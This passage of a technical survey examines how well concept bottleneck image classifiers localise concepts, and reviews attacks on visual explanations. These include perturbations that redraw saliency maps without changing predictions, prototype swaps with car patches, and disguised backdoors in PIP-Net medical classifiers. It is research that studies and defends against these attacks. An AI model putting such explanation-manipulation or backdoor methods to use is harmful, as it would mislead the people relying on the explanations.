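The proof multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, but the theorem doesn't assume independence and is false without it. For example, ten concepts might always occur together, in half of all birds. Every bird that has them also has a striped wing, and so do half of the other birds. With $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.5$ and $s=10$, the formula gives an error of about 0.1%. But ten concepts that always agree carry no more information than one, so the best possible error is 25%.

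The basic idea is still sound, since a network can predict a concept from others that reliably accompany it, as with the class-level playing cards in the previous section.

### Masks on birds and everyday objects

For CUB, Raman and colleagues blackened a circle around the point that marks each body part, with a radius of 30% of the image width, but left out pixels that were closer to another part. For COCO, they used ten kinds of object as concepts and blackened each object's bounding box. They compared an ordinary CBM with three variants: a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector; a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which also represents uncertainty; and a label-free CBM, which needs no human concept labels.

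| Images and model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, CBM | not reported | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | not reported | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | not reported | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | not reported | 0.008 | 0.007 |
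| COCO, CBM | not reported | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | not reported | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | not reported | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The results for shapes show that the metrics can differ widely. The ordinary CBM has the highest possible leakage, yet hiding the other shapes hardly affects the model. Hiding the named shape changes the score by 0.5 on average, about what one would expect if the network were then guessing. On ordinary images the network apparently relies on the correct region, but an optimised pattern elsewhere can override the evidence from that region.

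Raman and colleagues recommend the CEM and the ProbCBM partly because they have less leakage. But masking irrelevant regions changes these models' scores almost as much as masking relevant ones, so by the masking test they are much less local than the ordinary CBM.

On CUB, hiding one part rather than another makes almost no difference. The paper reports a difference of 4.7% for the ordinary CBM, which must be a relative figure, because the scores changed by 0.113 and 0.107. When the experimenters hid a bird's tail, for example, the model still predicted the tail's colour.

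The small size of these changes is harder to interpret. The paper describes the largest as a 15% loss in accuracy, but the metric measures scores, not accuracy, and averages them over all the concepts. A typical bird lacks most of these concepts. If the scores of absent concepts stay near zero, an average of 0.11 could hide much larger changes in the concepts that are present. In a separate test, Raman and colleagues looked only at confident predictions about the tail and found that even large masks did not change them much.

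### When the mask itself changes the score

If masking relevant and irrelevant regions has the same effect, the network may use the whole bird for every concept, or it may react to a black patch anywhere in the image because its training images had none. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a convolutional network that predicted the wrong class when experimenters hid a small part of the image, no matter which part. The network seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask.

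Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. For example, a black mask shaped like a long tail would still show that the tail is long. They propose layer masking and report that it greatly reduces the influence of a mask's shape and colour.

Raman and colleagues repeated the bird test, filling the hidden regions with the average colour of the training images instead of black, and got the same pattern. For instance, hiding the belly changed the scores for the back by 0.10. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the use of black, but a large patch of average colour is just as unlike the images the network was trained on.

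Retraining the network on the altered images addresses their unfamiliarity more directly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove and Retrain, the remedy mentioned in the first section, to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of the images' artificial look. After retraining, experimenters compare the accuracy with that obtained by removing random pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as one of the more defensible tests, but notes that each measurement requires training a new network.

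For concepts, retraining on altered images would often fail to show whether the original model used the hidden region. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy after retraining depends on how much information about the class the altered images still contain. If someone hid every tail in CUB and retrained a CBM on class-level labels, the model could learn to predict tail colour from the head. The test would then show only that the tail is redundant.

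A control that takes less work is to hide a random area instead. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the researchers blurred the named part of each bird, a random area, or an unrelated part, and measured how far the scores of present concepts fell. The patch network's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last two columns are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

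| Model | Named part | Random area | Unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch network | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

For the patch network, blurring the part a concept names lowers the concept's score, on average, more than five times as much as blurring a random area, so the blur alone can't explain the drop. But blurring an unrelated part has almost two thirds of the effect of blurring the named one. The effect also varies by body part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. This supports the finding from the patch locations that the network often uses the head to predict concepts about the rest of the bird.

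The CEM's concept scores barely change under any of the masks, yet blurring the named part changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Its label predictor receives the concept vectors, which contain more information than the scores. A user would see a different predicted species beside an almost unchanged list of concepts.

### Where a concept responds

Huang and colleagues measure position instead, with the box test described in the previous section. Their box is 90 by 90 pixels. If $I_j$ is the set of images that have concept $j$, $r_j(x)$ the box around the map's strongest point and $p_j(x)$ the annotated part, the concept trustworthiness score is

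$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb 1\big[p_j(x)\subseteq r_j(x)\big]$$

They crop and resize the birds so that the box covers a similar share of each. For ordinary CBMs they use Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, because it gave the best results of the methods they tried.

On a scale from 0 to 100, ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7 and 26.2. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, as is usual for such networks, the box would cover 16% of the image, and a randomly placed box would contain a given part at most 16% of the time. On that assumption, the five convolutional networks scored only slightly above 16, and the three transformers scored below it, at 11.7 to 13.7. The network with the lowest score had the highest species accuracy, 81.5%. The transformers may have scored low partly because the mapping method, Grad-CAM++, was designed for convolutional networks.

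The CUB results for the ProbCBM, 0.008 and 0.007, show that hiding a single part makes little difference, but they don't indicate where the model finds its evidence. A map's strongest point suggests a location without requiring the experimenter to alter the image. However, it doesn't show how much the score depends on that location, and it inherits any error in the map.

Huang and colleagues' own model scored between 42.4 and 70.5. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they took this model's maps from its internal comparisons with learned image features rather than from Grad-CAM++. They therefore added a test in which they blacked out the image regions that concepts refer to. Concept accuracy fell much more in the full model than in a simpler version, although the two had been similarly accurate before. The test did not include an ordinary CBM.

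*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* shows that heat maps and deletion tests can disagree. On animal photographs, the highlighted area in the new model's Grad-CAM maps included the named part in 82.4% of cases, but the model kept 88.4% of its concept score on average when the researchers blackened a box around that part. The training explains some of this gap, because it includes a penalty that pushes a quantity almost identical to the Grad-CAM map towards the right region. The deletion test is therefore the more independent check.

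Percentages of a score can also make a change look smaller than it is. On CUB, an older label-free model kept 87.2% of its score after deletion, an average drop of 0.11. That is a fall from about 0.86 to 0.75, which lowers the logit by roughly 40%, from about 1.8 to 1.1. The researchers did not black out random boxes for comparison, so the black box itself may have caused some of the drop.

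## Models that produce a map for each concept

Region tests examine one part of a photograph at a time, and a heat map computed after training may misrepresent the network. Some researchers have therefore designed CBMs that compute a map for every concept as part of making the prediction. Such a map helps trace an attack only to the extent that the concept scores depend on it, which varies a lot between designs.

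### How SL-CBM computes maps and scores

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained image network. In the main experiments, this is a version of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The image encoder turns the photograph into a grid of cells, each with its own list of features, and into one summary of the whole image. A concept encoder represents each concept in the same feature space. Both encoders stay fixed during training. (The paper also swaps the letters $f$ and $g$.)

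The calculation then splits into two branches. In one, the model compares the image summary with each concept, which gives one similarity value per concept. In the other, a $1\times1$ convolution produces the concept maps by applying the same weights to every cell separately:

$$m_j(u,v)=\sum_d \theta_{jd}\,F_d(u,v)$$

Here $F_d(u,v)$ is feature $d$ in the cell at row $u$ and column $v$, and $\theta_{jd}$ is a learned weight for concept $j$.

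A cross-attention module combines the two branches. Cross-attention computes a weighted mixture of one set of values, weighting each value according to how well it matches another set. Here the module outputs the concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. The model also produces a map for each class by adding up the concept maps, using the linear layer's weights.

The label depends only partly on the maps, because the scores also use similarity values that come from the whole image. An attack could lower the "brown crown" score mainly through the similarity values, and the map would then show little of the cause. The paper doesn't measure how much each branch contributes. One could measure this by combining the clean photograph's maps with the attacked photograph's similarity values, and then the reverse.

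### The training losses

The total loss has four terms:

$$L=\lambda_{ce}L_{ce}+\lambda_{ca}L_{ca}+\lambda_eL_e+\lambda_cL_c$$

$L_{ce}$ penalises a wrong class, $L_{ca}$ penalises wrong concepts, and $L_e$ is meant to keep the maps sparse. The optional term $L_c$ pulls the concept scores of similar images together. The default weights are 1, 10,000, 5 and 0, respectively.

The concept term compares the scores with the true labels after applying a softmax to both, which turns each list into positive numbers that add up to 1. With 18 concepts, of which four are present, the targets are about 0.109 for a present concept and 0.040 for an absent one. The scores match these targets whenever every present concept scores exactly 1 higher than every absent one. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so a fixed threshold such as 0.5 has no meaning. Zhang and colleagues instead predict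 the $k$ concepts with the highest scores, where $k$ is the true number of concepts in the image.

This changes what concept erasure means, because an attacker could remove "horn" from the list by raising another concept above it, without changing the score or map for "horn". An experimenter would therefore also have to look at the map of the concept that replaced it.

The sparsity term is the entropy at each cell, taken over the concepts according to the printed formula. It is lowest when the values at every cell are concentrated on a single concept. This should make the maps for different concepts less alike, but it also pushes a cell in the sky towards a single concept, even if no concept describes the sky.

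### Measured locality and accuracy

The main tests use RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes, with 18 attributes and an outline of each attribute's region. Zhang and colleagues compared SL-CBM with two earlier designs. PCBM converts a trained network into a CBM afterwards, and CSS builds on CLIP, like SL-CBM. They turned each map into a highlighted area $B$ and compared it with the outlined area $M$. Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard similarity applied to areas, and the Dice coefficient is a close relative. They added a "compact" version that divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone:

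$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|},\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2|B\cap M|}{|B|+|M|},\qquad \text{compact IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B|}$$

They also masked images with the maps and measured how the class probability changed. The average drop is the loss of probability (lower is better), the average increase is the share of images whose probability rose, and the average gain is the size of the rise. The table gives the results for concept maps, in per cent.

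| Model | Class accuracy | IoU | Dice | Compact IoU | Drop | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, ResNet-50 | 89.05 | 6.16 | 9.90 | 21.61 | 0.62 | 46.73 | 0.67 |
| PCBM, transformer | 90.18 | 4.65 | 7.34 | 13.87 | 0.55 | 65.38 | 9.69 |
| CSS | 98.68 | 17.13 | 25.76 | 39.32 | 7.30 | 34.28 | 10.53 |
| SL-CBM | 99.11 | 16.21 | 24.44 | 44.57 | 3.65 | 47.87 | 13.36 |

SL-CBM has the highest class accuracy, and its concept accuracy (90.16%) is higher than that of CSS (85.69%). The paper's text says SL-CBM surpasses the other models in locality when outlines are available, but CSS scores slightly higher on IoU and Dice. SL-CBM leads on compact IoU, which ignores any part of the outlined area that the map misses, so a map that highlighted a single spot within an outlined wing would score 100%.

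The comparison is also uneven because SL-CBM produces its own maps, while the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues themselves describe as unreliable for the transformer models. We can't tell whether SL-CBM is more local or just has a better method of drawing maps. Applying Grad-CAM to SL-CBM too would help to distinguish these explanations.

The masking measures have a different limitation. As the paper defines them, they track the class probability even when the mask is the map of one concept, so a good value doesn't show that the map for "horn" contains what the model needs to detect a horn. Zhang and colleagues state a suitable criterion, that a concept should score highest after its own map has masked the image, but they don't report how often this happens.

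On CUB, with a ResNet-18, SL-CBM's class accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for PCBM and 51.2% for CSS. Its average gain of 10.6 was again the highest. Of the three models, only SL-CBM's predictions improved when Zhang and colleagues replaced concept scores with the true values.

### Scores pooled from maps

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, use a simpler design, SALF-CBM, which predicts the class entirely from the maps. They first use a language model to generate the concepts, 370 for CUB. Then they draw a red circle with a radius of 32 pixels at each of 49 positions in a training photograph, one at a time, and use CLIP to measure how well each concept matches each resulting image. This gives a 7 by 7 grid of target values per concept. A $1\times1$ convolution on top of a trained image network learns to reproduce these values. The model then pools each map into one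 score and predicts the class from the scores with a linear layer.

If the pooling is an average, which seems the natural reading, the score is

$$s_j=\frac1{49}\sum_{u,v}m_j(u,v)$$

SALF-CBM loses little accuracy compared with the original network. With a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, it reached 74.35% on CUB and 75.32% on ImageNet, while the original network with a similar layer reached 75.96% and 74.35%. Without the sparsity constraint, SALF-CBM reached 76.21% on CUB and the original network 76.70%. The original network was a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. If Zhang and colleagues used the same one, their 60.9% is a loss of about 16 points. Their paper doesn't show such a loss because it has no row for a plain network.

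Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects. SALF-CBM classified 76.94% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.04% for FullGrad, the best of the six other methods. FullGrad had a higher mean average precision (88.35% against 85.31%). For this test they replaced the concepts with whole classes, such as "an image of a goose", so the results don't show whether the model can locate a concept such as a goose's bill.

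A user can also edit the maps. SALF-CBM labelled a photograph of traffic lights "parking meter", and its maps showed mostly sign-related concepts in the area of the lights. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 in that area, and the prediction became correct. This shows that the label depends on the map, but the test changed a region of the map, not of the photograph.

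The training targets are less local than the grid suggests, because CLIP always receives the whole photograph. When the circle is in the sky, the wren is still in view. CLIP also tends to detect things that are absent, a problem that *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examines in CBMs. The loss compares each cell with its targets across all training photographs, after subtracting the average for that position. It therefore rewards a cell for having higher values in the right photographs, but doesn't directly compare the cells within one photograph, as a reader of a heat map does.

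### Bounding boxes in training

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses concept positions only in training. A language model generates concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, searches the photographs of that class for them. If it finds a concept with enough confidence, the photograph gets that concept label and a bounding box. Training sometimes uses a photograph cropped to one of its boxes, with that concept as the only one to predict. The finished model computes concept scores from a single set of features for the whole image and the class label from those scores, so it has no concept maps.

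Measured against CUB's own labels, Grounding DINO found 96.9% of the concepts present, but only 71.6% of its detections were correct. It searches only for concepts suggested for the species and detects so many of them that its labels may be fairly close to one fixed list per species.

VLG-CBM still reached 75.79% accuracy on CUB when each class could use only five concepts on average, compared with 76.70% for the plain network. Cropping to the boxes hardly changed the accuracy, which was 75.73% without crops and 75.83% at the best setting.

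Training with boxes doesn't seem to have made VLG-CBM rely on the part of the image that each concept names. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* tested it on CUB with Grad-CAM and found that the highlighted area included the named part for 53.8% of concepts, compared with 65.3% for an older label-free model trained without boxes. When a box around the part was blacked out, VLG-CBM kept 90.4% of its concept score on average. Its concept lists do seem better, since GPT-4o judged that 68% of the concepts behind its predictions were in the image, compared with 45% for the older model.

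| Model | Where the concept scores come from | Does the label depend on a concept map? |
|---|---|---|
| SL-CBM | Maps and whole-image similarities, mixed by cross-attention | Partly |
| SALF-CBM | Pooled maps | Entirely |
| VLG-CBM | Description of the whole image | It has no map |

### Dividing a change over the cells

A score pooled by averaging makes an attack easier to trace. If $m_j$ is the map for the clean photograph and $m'_j$ the map for the attacked one, the change in the score is

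$$\Delta s_j=\frac1{49}\sum_{u,v}\big[m'_j(u,v)-m_j(u,v)\big]$$

Each cell has an exact share of the change, and the shares add up to the total. The experimenter needs only the two maps, not a baseline image, a gradient or a sum over intermediate images. Because a linear layer produces the label, one can divide the change in a class score in the same way, first over the concepts and then over the cells. The division applies to the score before any sigmoid.

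SL-CBM doesn't allow this, because its cross-attention weights can change together with the maps. If the model took the highest cell as the score, there would be no division over all the cells either.

An ordinary CBM can have the same property without being designed for it. Many networks average their last grid of features and then apply a linear concept layer. The order of these two steps makes no difference:

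$$\sum_d\theta_{jd}\Big(\frac1{49}\sum_{u,v}F_d(u,v)\Big)=\frac1{49}\sum_{u,v}\Big(\sum_d\theta_{jd}F_d(u,v)\Big)$$

The inner sum on the right is a concept map. One could therefore compute an exact map for VLG-CBM when it uses a ResNet-18, which averages its grid in this way. Grad-CAM gives the same cell contributions in such a network, except that it sets negative ones to zero, and an attack may well work through negative contributions. SALF-CBM is trained differently, with a loss that pushes each cell towards a target for its own position.

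Exact division also doesn't show that the concept names fit, because the equation holds for any weights, including random ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested a concept layer of 512 random units on CUB, and the model still identified 68.91% of the birds using five "concepts" per class. Each of those units would have a map with exact shares, although none of them represents anything.

### From a cell to the pixels

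A cell's share of the change can't be attributed only to the pixels underneath it, because the cell can respond to a much larger area. Based on the sizes and spacing of the filters in a ResNet-18, each cell in the last layer can depend on an area 435 pixels wide. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so even a corner cell can respond to almost the entire photograph. Pixels near the centre of the area normally have more influence, but this may not hold for a particular concept. In a transformer, every cell can exchange information with every other from the first layer.

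We can see the consequence by splitting the three-region network into two cells. Its logit for "striped wing" was $2W+6K-4.2$, where $W$ is the brightness of the wing and $K$ that of the background. Suppose the logit is the sum of a cell over the wing and a cell over the background:

$$m_{\text{wing}}=2W+5K-2.1,\qquad m_{\text{background}}=K-2.1$$

The attacker again lowers both brightness values by 0.1. The table divides the change in the logit by cell and by pixels.

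| | Due to wing pixels | Due to background pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing cell | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Background cell | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

According to the map, the wing accounts for 87.5% of the change, but the wing pixels actually account for 25%. Both breakdowns add up to exactly −0.8, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the difference. A defender who relied on the map would protect the wing, although the attack worked mostly through the background.

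An experimenter could fill in such a table for a real network by treating each cell as a separate output and following it from the clean image to the attacked one, as in the section on tracing an erased concept. They could also restore the background pixels and record every cell, although the results may not be additive if the regions interact.

One version of SALF-CBM, described in an appendix, makes the gap larger. Benou and Riklin Raviv attach a transformer's summary of the whole image to the features of every cell. Because the $1\times1$ convolution uses the same weights everywhere, the summary adds the same amount to all 49 cells of a concept's map. If an attack changes the summary by altering a few pixels on the crown, the effect through the summary will appear evenly across the photograph.

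Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, avoid most of this mixing. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, cuts the photograph into segments and runs the image network on each segment separately, so the features of one segment contain nothing from the others. It computes a concept list and a class score $g_i$ for each segment, then adds the class scores with attention weights $\alpha_i$:

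$$\ell=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The class score is now an exact sum of contributions from known groups of pixels, but a change in the score is still harder to trace because raising one segment's weight lowers the others. Suppose a bird segment has $g=2$, a background segment has $g=0$, and both have a weight of 0.5, so the class score is 1. An attacker changes only the background and raises its weight to 0.75, which lowers the bird's weight to 0.25. The bird's contribution falls from 1 to 0.5, although none of its pixels have changed. An attack might also alter the segments, since the programs that find them use the whole photograph.

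### Misleading backgrounds and adversarial perturbations

Waterbirds is a dataset of CUB birds on new backgrounds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, and the test includes birds on the wrong background. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Eisenberg and colleagues compared several models on this dataset. They used their own version of SALF-CBM because the full training code was not available.

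| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.82% | 54.62% |
| PCBM | 80.58% | 57.89% |
| SALF-CBM | 78.89% | 65.11% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.73% | 72.00% |
| GroupDRO, not a CBM | 96.0% | 86.0% |

SALF-CBM did better in the worst group than the two CBMs without maps, but it still misclassified about a third of those birds, where guessing between the two classes would misclassify half. Using the maps in its computation did not stop the model from relying on the background. SEG-MIL-CBM did better, but in one experiment the full model reached 71.29% and a version that treated the whole photograph as one segment reached 68.69%. GroupDRO, which uses group information in training, did far better than all the CBMs.

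In a separate test on 1,000 images, Eisenberg and colleagues removed the background segments from SEG-MIL-CBM's input, and worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The background had therefore affected the predictions even though the model scores each segment separately.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, apparently after training it on ordinary CUB photographs. Accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83% for VLG-CBM and from 76.70% to 69.83% for the plain network. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the training was different.

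All of these tests measure the class, not the concepts. An experimenter could also use the pasted birds to measure the gap between cells and pixels directly, by placing one bird on two backgrounds and subtracting one concept map from the other. Since the bird's pixels are identical in both images, any change in the cells over the middle of its body must come from the background.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of SL-CBM, SALF-CBM or VLG-CBM under adversarial perturbations. The closest work is *Interpretable but Fragile?*, but its main experiments use PCBM, which produces no maps of its own. The paper also tests PixPNet, which bases its predictions on localised image parts. It compares PixPNet's class predictions before and after each change to the image, but not the parts the model used.

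## Attacks on the visual explanation itself

In the attacks described so far, any change in a saliency map is a side effect of a change in the concepts or the label. An attacker can also target the map itself and leave the prediction unchanged. Researchers have done this with ordinary classifiers since 2017, and related attacks exist for networks that explain a prediction with example images.

### Small changes that redraw a saliency map

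Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small perturbation that changes a saliency map $M$ most while the predicted label stays the same:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(M(x),\,M(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\;\text{ and the same predicted label}$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two maps differ. Sinha and colleagues later posed the same problem for CBMs, replacing the map with the concept scores.

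The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. One attack lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changing pixel values by at most 8 on a 255-step scale moved the map from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer truck". No attack in the main experiment changed the network's predicted label, and its confidence barely changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three mapping methods to manipulate.

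Ghorbani and colleagues also ran a random-noise control, which is missing from most of the concept attacks. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That is still far more than the roughly 2% expected by chance in a 224 by 224 image, and the general shape of the maps mostly stayed the same. Comparing the top pixels before and after concept erasure would therefore show a large change even if the perturbation affected the map no more than noise does.

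Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made a network produce a map of their choice. If $M^t$ is the target map and $F(x)$ the list of class probabilities, they changed the photograph to minimise

$$\|M(x+\delta)-M^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|^2$$

The first term makes the map more like the target, and the second keeps the network's output the same. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog was changed to look like the map for a cat. In another, the map was changed to show a message that it had been manipulated.

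The experiments covered six explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with 100 photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the list of probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

### Why the map can change when the score does not

The section on tracing an erased concept included a network with the logit $4\max(W,K)-2.2$ for "striped wing", where a tiny difference between the wing's brightness $W$ and the background's brightness $K$ decided which region received the whole attribution. An attacker can exploit this by lowering the wing by 0.001 and raising the background by 0.001:

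| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, background | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.600, 0.601 |
| Logit | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Gradient, wing and background | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients from black, wing and background | 2.404, 0 | 0, 2.404 |
| Logit with the wing blacked out | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| Logit with the background blacked out | 0.204 | 0.200 |

The concept score is exactly the same, but both maps move entirely from the wing to the background. The region tests hardly change.

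Dombrowski and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In the example, the surface has a right-angled corner at $(0.601,\,0.601)$, and the two photographs lie on either side of that corner. In networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0,z)$, these surfaces have many such corners.

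To get a bound, they replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly the original corner, and a small one gives a gentle curve. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1 and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two images along the surface, then

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le\beta\,C\,d(x,x')$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights. The result requires that the gradient doesn't get too close to zero in the area. It is an upper limit, so it explains why a smaller $\beta$ should help a defender but doesn't prove that any particular network is easy to attack.

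Ghorbani and colleagues give a related explanation in terms of second derivatives, but their simplest example doesn't quite work. They consider a score $q(w\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a curved function such as a sigmoid, and show that a perturbation can change every pixel's gradient considerably. However, all the gradients change by the same factor, and their maps are rescaled to add up to 1, so this model's map would stay the same. To move importance from one region to another, a network needs units that respond to different combinations of pixels, like the two inputs of the maximum above.

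They also argue that the mapping method isn't flawed. Each gradient map correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes in one photograph, either the original or the altered one. In the example, slightly brightening the background changes the network's response to the altered photograph but not to the original. It is a mistake to read either map as a description of how the network recognises striped wings in general.

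An attacker who can retrain the network can change the map without altering the photograph. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that the map can be manipulated arbitrarily because real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. For instance, if the wing ($W$) were 0.3 brighter than the background ($K$) in every photograph, the logits $2W+6K-4.2$ and $8W-6$ would always agree, even though the first has most of its gradient on the background and the second has none there. They would differ only on images where the wing is not exactly 0.3 brighter than the background.

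### Smoother maps and adversarial training

The bound suggests a defence that does not change the network's predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus units with a $\beta$ of around 1. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps of manipulated photographs returned to the original ones. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but had to process 10 to 50 noisy copies of each photograph.

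In the wing example, we can write the maximum as $K+\max(0,\,W-K)$ and round its corner with $\beta=1$. The gradients for wing and background are then about 2.001 and 1.999 for the original photograph and the reverse for the altered one, so a viewer would see no difference.

The smoothed map, however, describes a softened copy of the network. With a wing at 0.9 and a background at 0.2, it would give the background a third of the gradient, although small changes to the background have no effect on the real score. Dombrowski and colleagues also observe that gradient maps with a small $\beta$ start to resemble those of LRP and guided backpropagation, the latter of which failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Stability alone is a poor goal, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. After concept erasure, strong smoothing could hide a real change in the evidence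 as well as a manipulated one.

Another option is to train the network itself to have stable maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a form of adversarial training that perturbs each training image to change its saliency map and penalises the network for the change. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gradient maps became significantly more robust with little effect on accuracy. The maps of unaltered digits also looked better. Digits are much easier to defend than photographs of birds, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that even CIFAR-10's small colour images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

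### Birds explained by car patches

A prototype network stores vectors, called prototypes, each computed from a patch of a training photograph. It compares the patches of a new photograph with the prototypes and predicts the class from the similarity scores. To explain the prediction, it shows the user pairs of patches, such as a bird's wing in the new photograph beside a wing from a training photograph.

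In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored bird patches with patches of cars. They first trained ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, on CUB. They then replaced each stored vector with the most similar vector from patches in a collection of car photographs. Further training of the final layer corrected some of the resulting errors.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three transformers on CUB. For comparison, Baniecki and Biecek also used patches of bird species that CUB doesn't contain, and tried a simpler method that introduces the car patches during the original training.

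| Transformer | Original bird patches | Other species, swapped in | Cars, swapped in | Cars, introduced in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 |

The best model lost only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the DeiT-Small model recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye was similar to a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matched black wings to black car doors.

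The new vectors were the closest available to the old ones, so the network probably still detects many of the same features in birds, though it now illustrates them with car photographs. The pictures are accurate in a narrow sense, because each stored vector does come from the car patch shown. The experiment also weakens the evidence from ordinary prototype networks. If a headlight can replace an eye with almost no loss of accuracy, a convincing pair of bird patches doesn't show that the network compares them as a person would.

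A user would notice cars in a bird classifier's explanations, at least if the patches weren't too small. Patches from unfamiliar bird species would be much harder to spot, and they reduce accuracy by a similarly small amount.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that does not tie each prototype to a stored patch. They used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. A small pattern in a corner of the image switches the prediction, for example from benign to malignant. In the "disguising" version, training also pushes the explanation to stay close to the one for the image without the pattern. This version succeeded in 74.6% to 91.0% of cases, depending on the network and dataset. The "red herring" version, which lets the explanation change to support the new prediction, succeeded in 77.9% to 97.3%.

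The disguising attack changes the prediction and keeps the visual explanation, which is the reverse of what Ghorbani and colleagues did. It sometimes failed for a particular corner or pattern, and the explanation then highlighted the pattern as the reason for the new prediction.

### Why concept bottleneck models might resist

Baniecki and Biecek suggest CBMs for applications where security matters. In a CBM, each unit gets its meaning from concept labels, so there are no stored patches to replace. They expect a backdoor to be easier to discover because a person can compare the named concepts with the photograph. They also expect fewer shortcuts when the set of concepts is restricted. They did not test any of this on a CBM.

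The argument about stored patches is correct, but it concerns a different target from concept erasure. Replacing prototypes requires access to the model and changes what a unit appears to mean. To erase "brown crown", an attacker only has to alter a photograph, which changes the unit's value for that photograph but not its meaning. A CBM can therefore be immune to the first attack and vulnerable to the second. Li and colleagues classify erasure, introduction and confounding as attacks on explanations, since a CBM's concept list is its explanation.

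The expectation about backdoors is less certain. Baniecki and Biecek write that no work on backdoors in CBMs exists, which overlooks CAT from the year before. CAT partly supports their expectation, because its trigger is a pattern of concepts and would appear in the list. But a pattern in the corner of an image might change the label and leave the list intact, as the attack by Opsahl and Antun does. The misplaced maps on CUB also suggest that restricting the concepts doesn't prevent shortcuts in how the model computes the scores from the pixels.

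### Altering the images that define a concept

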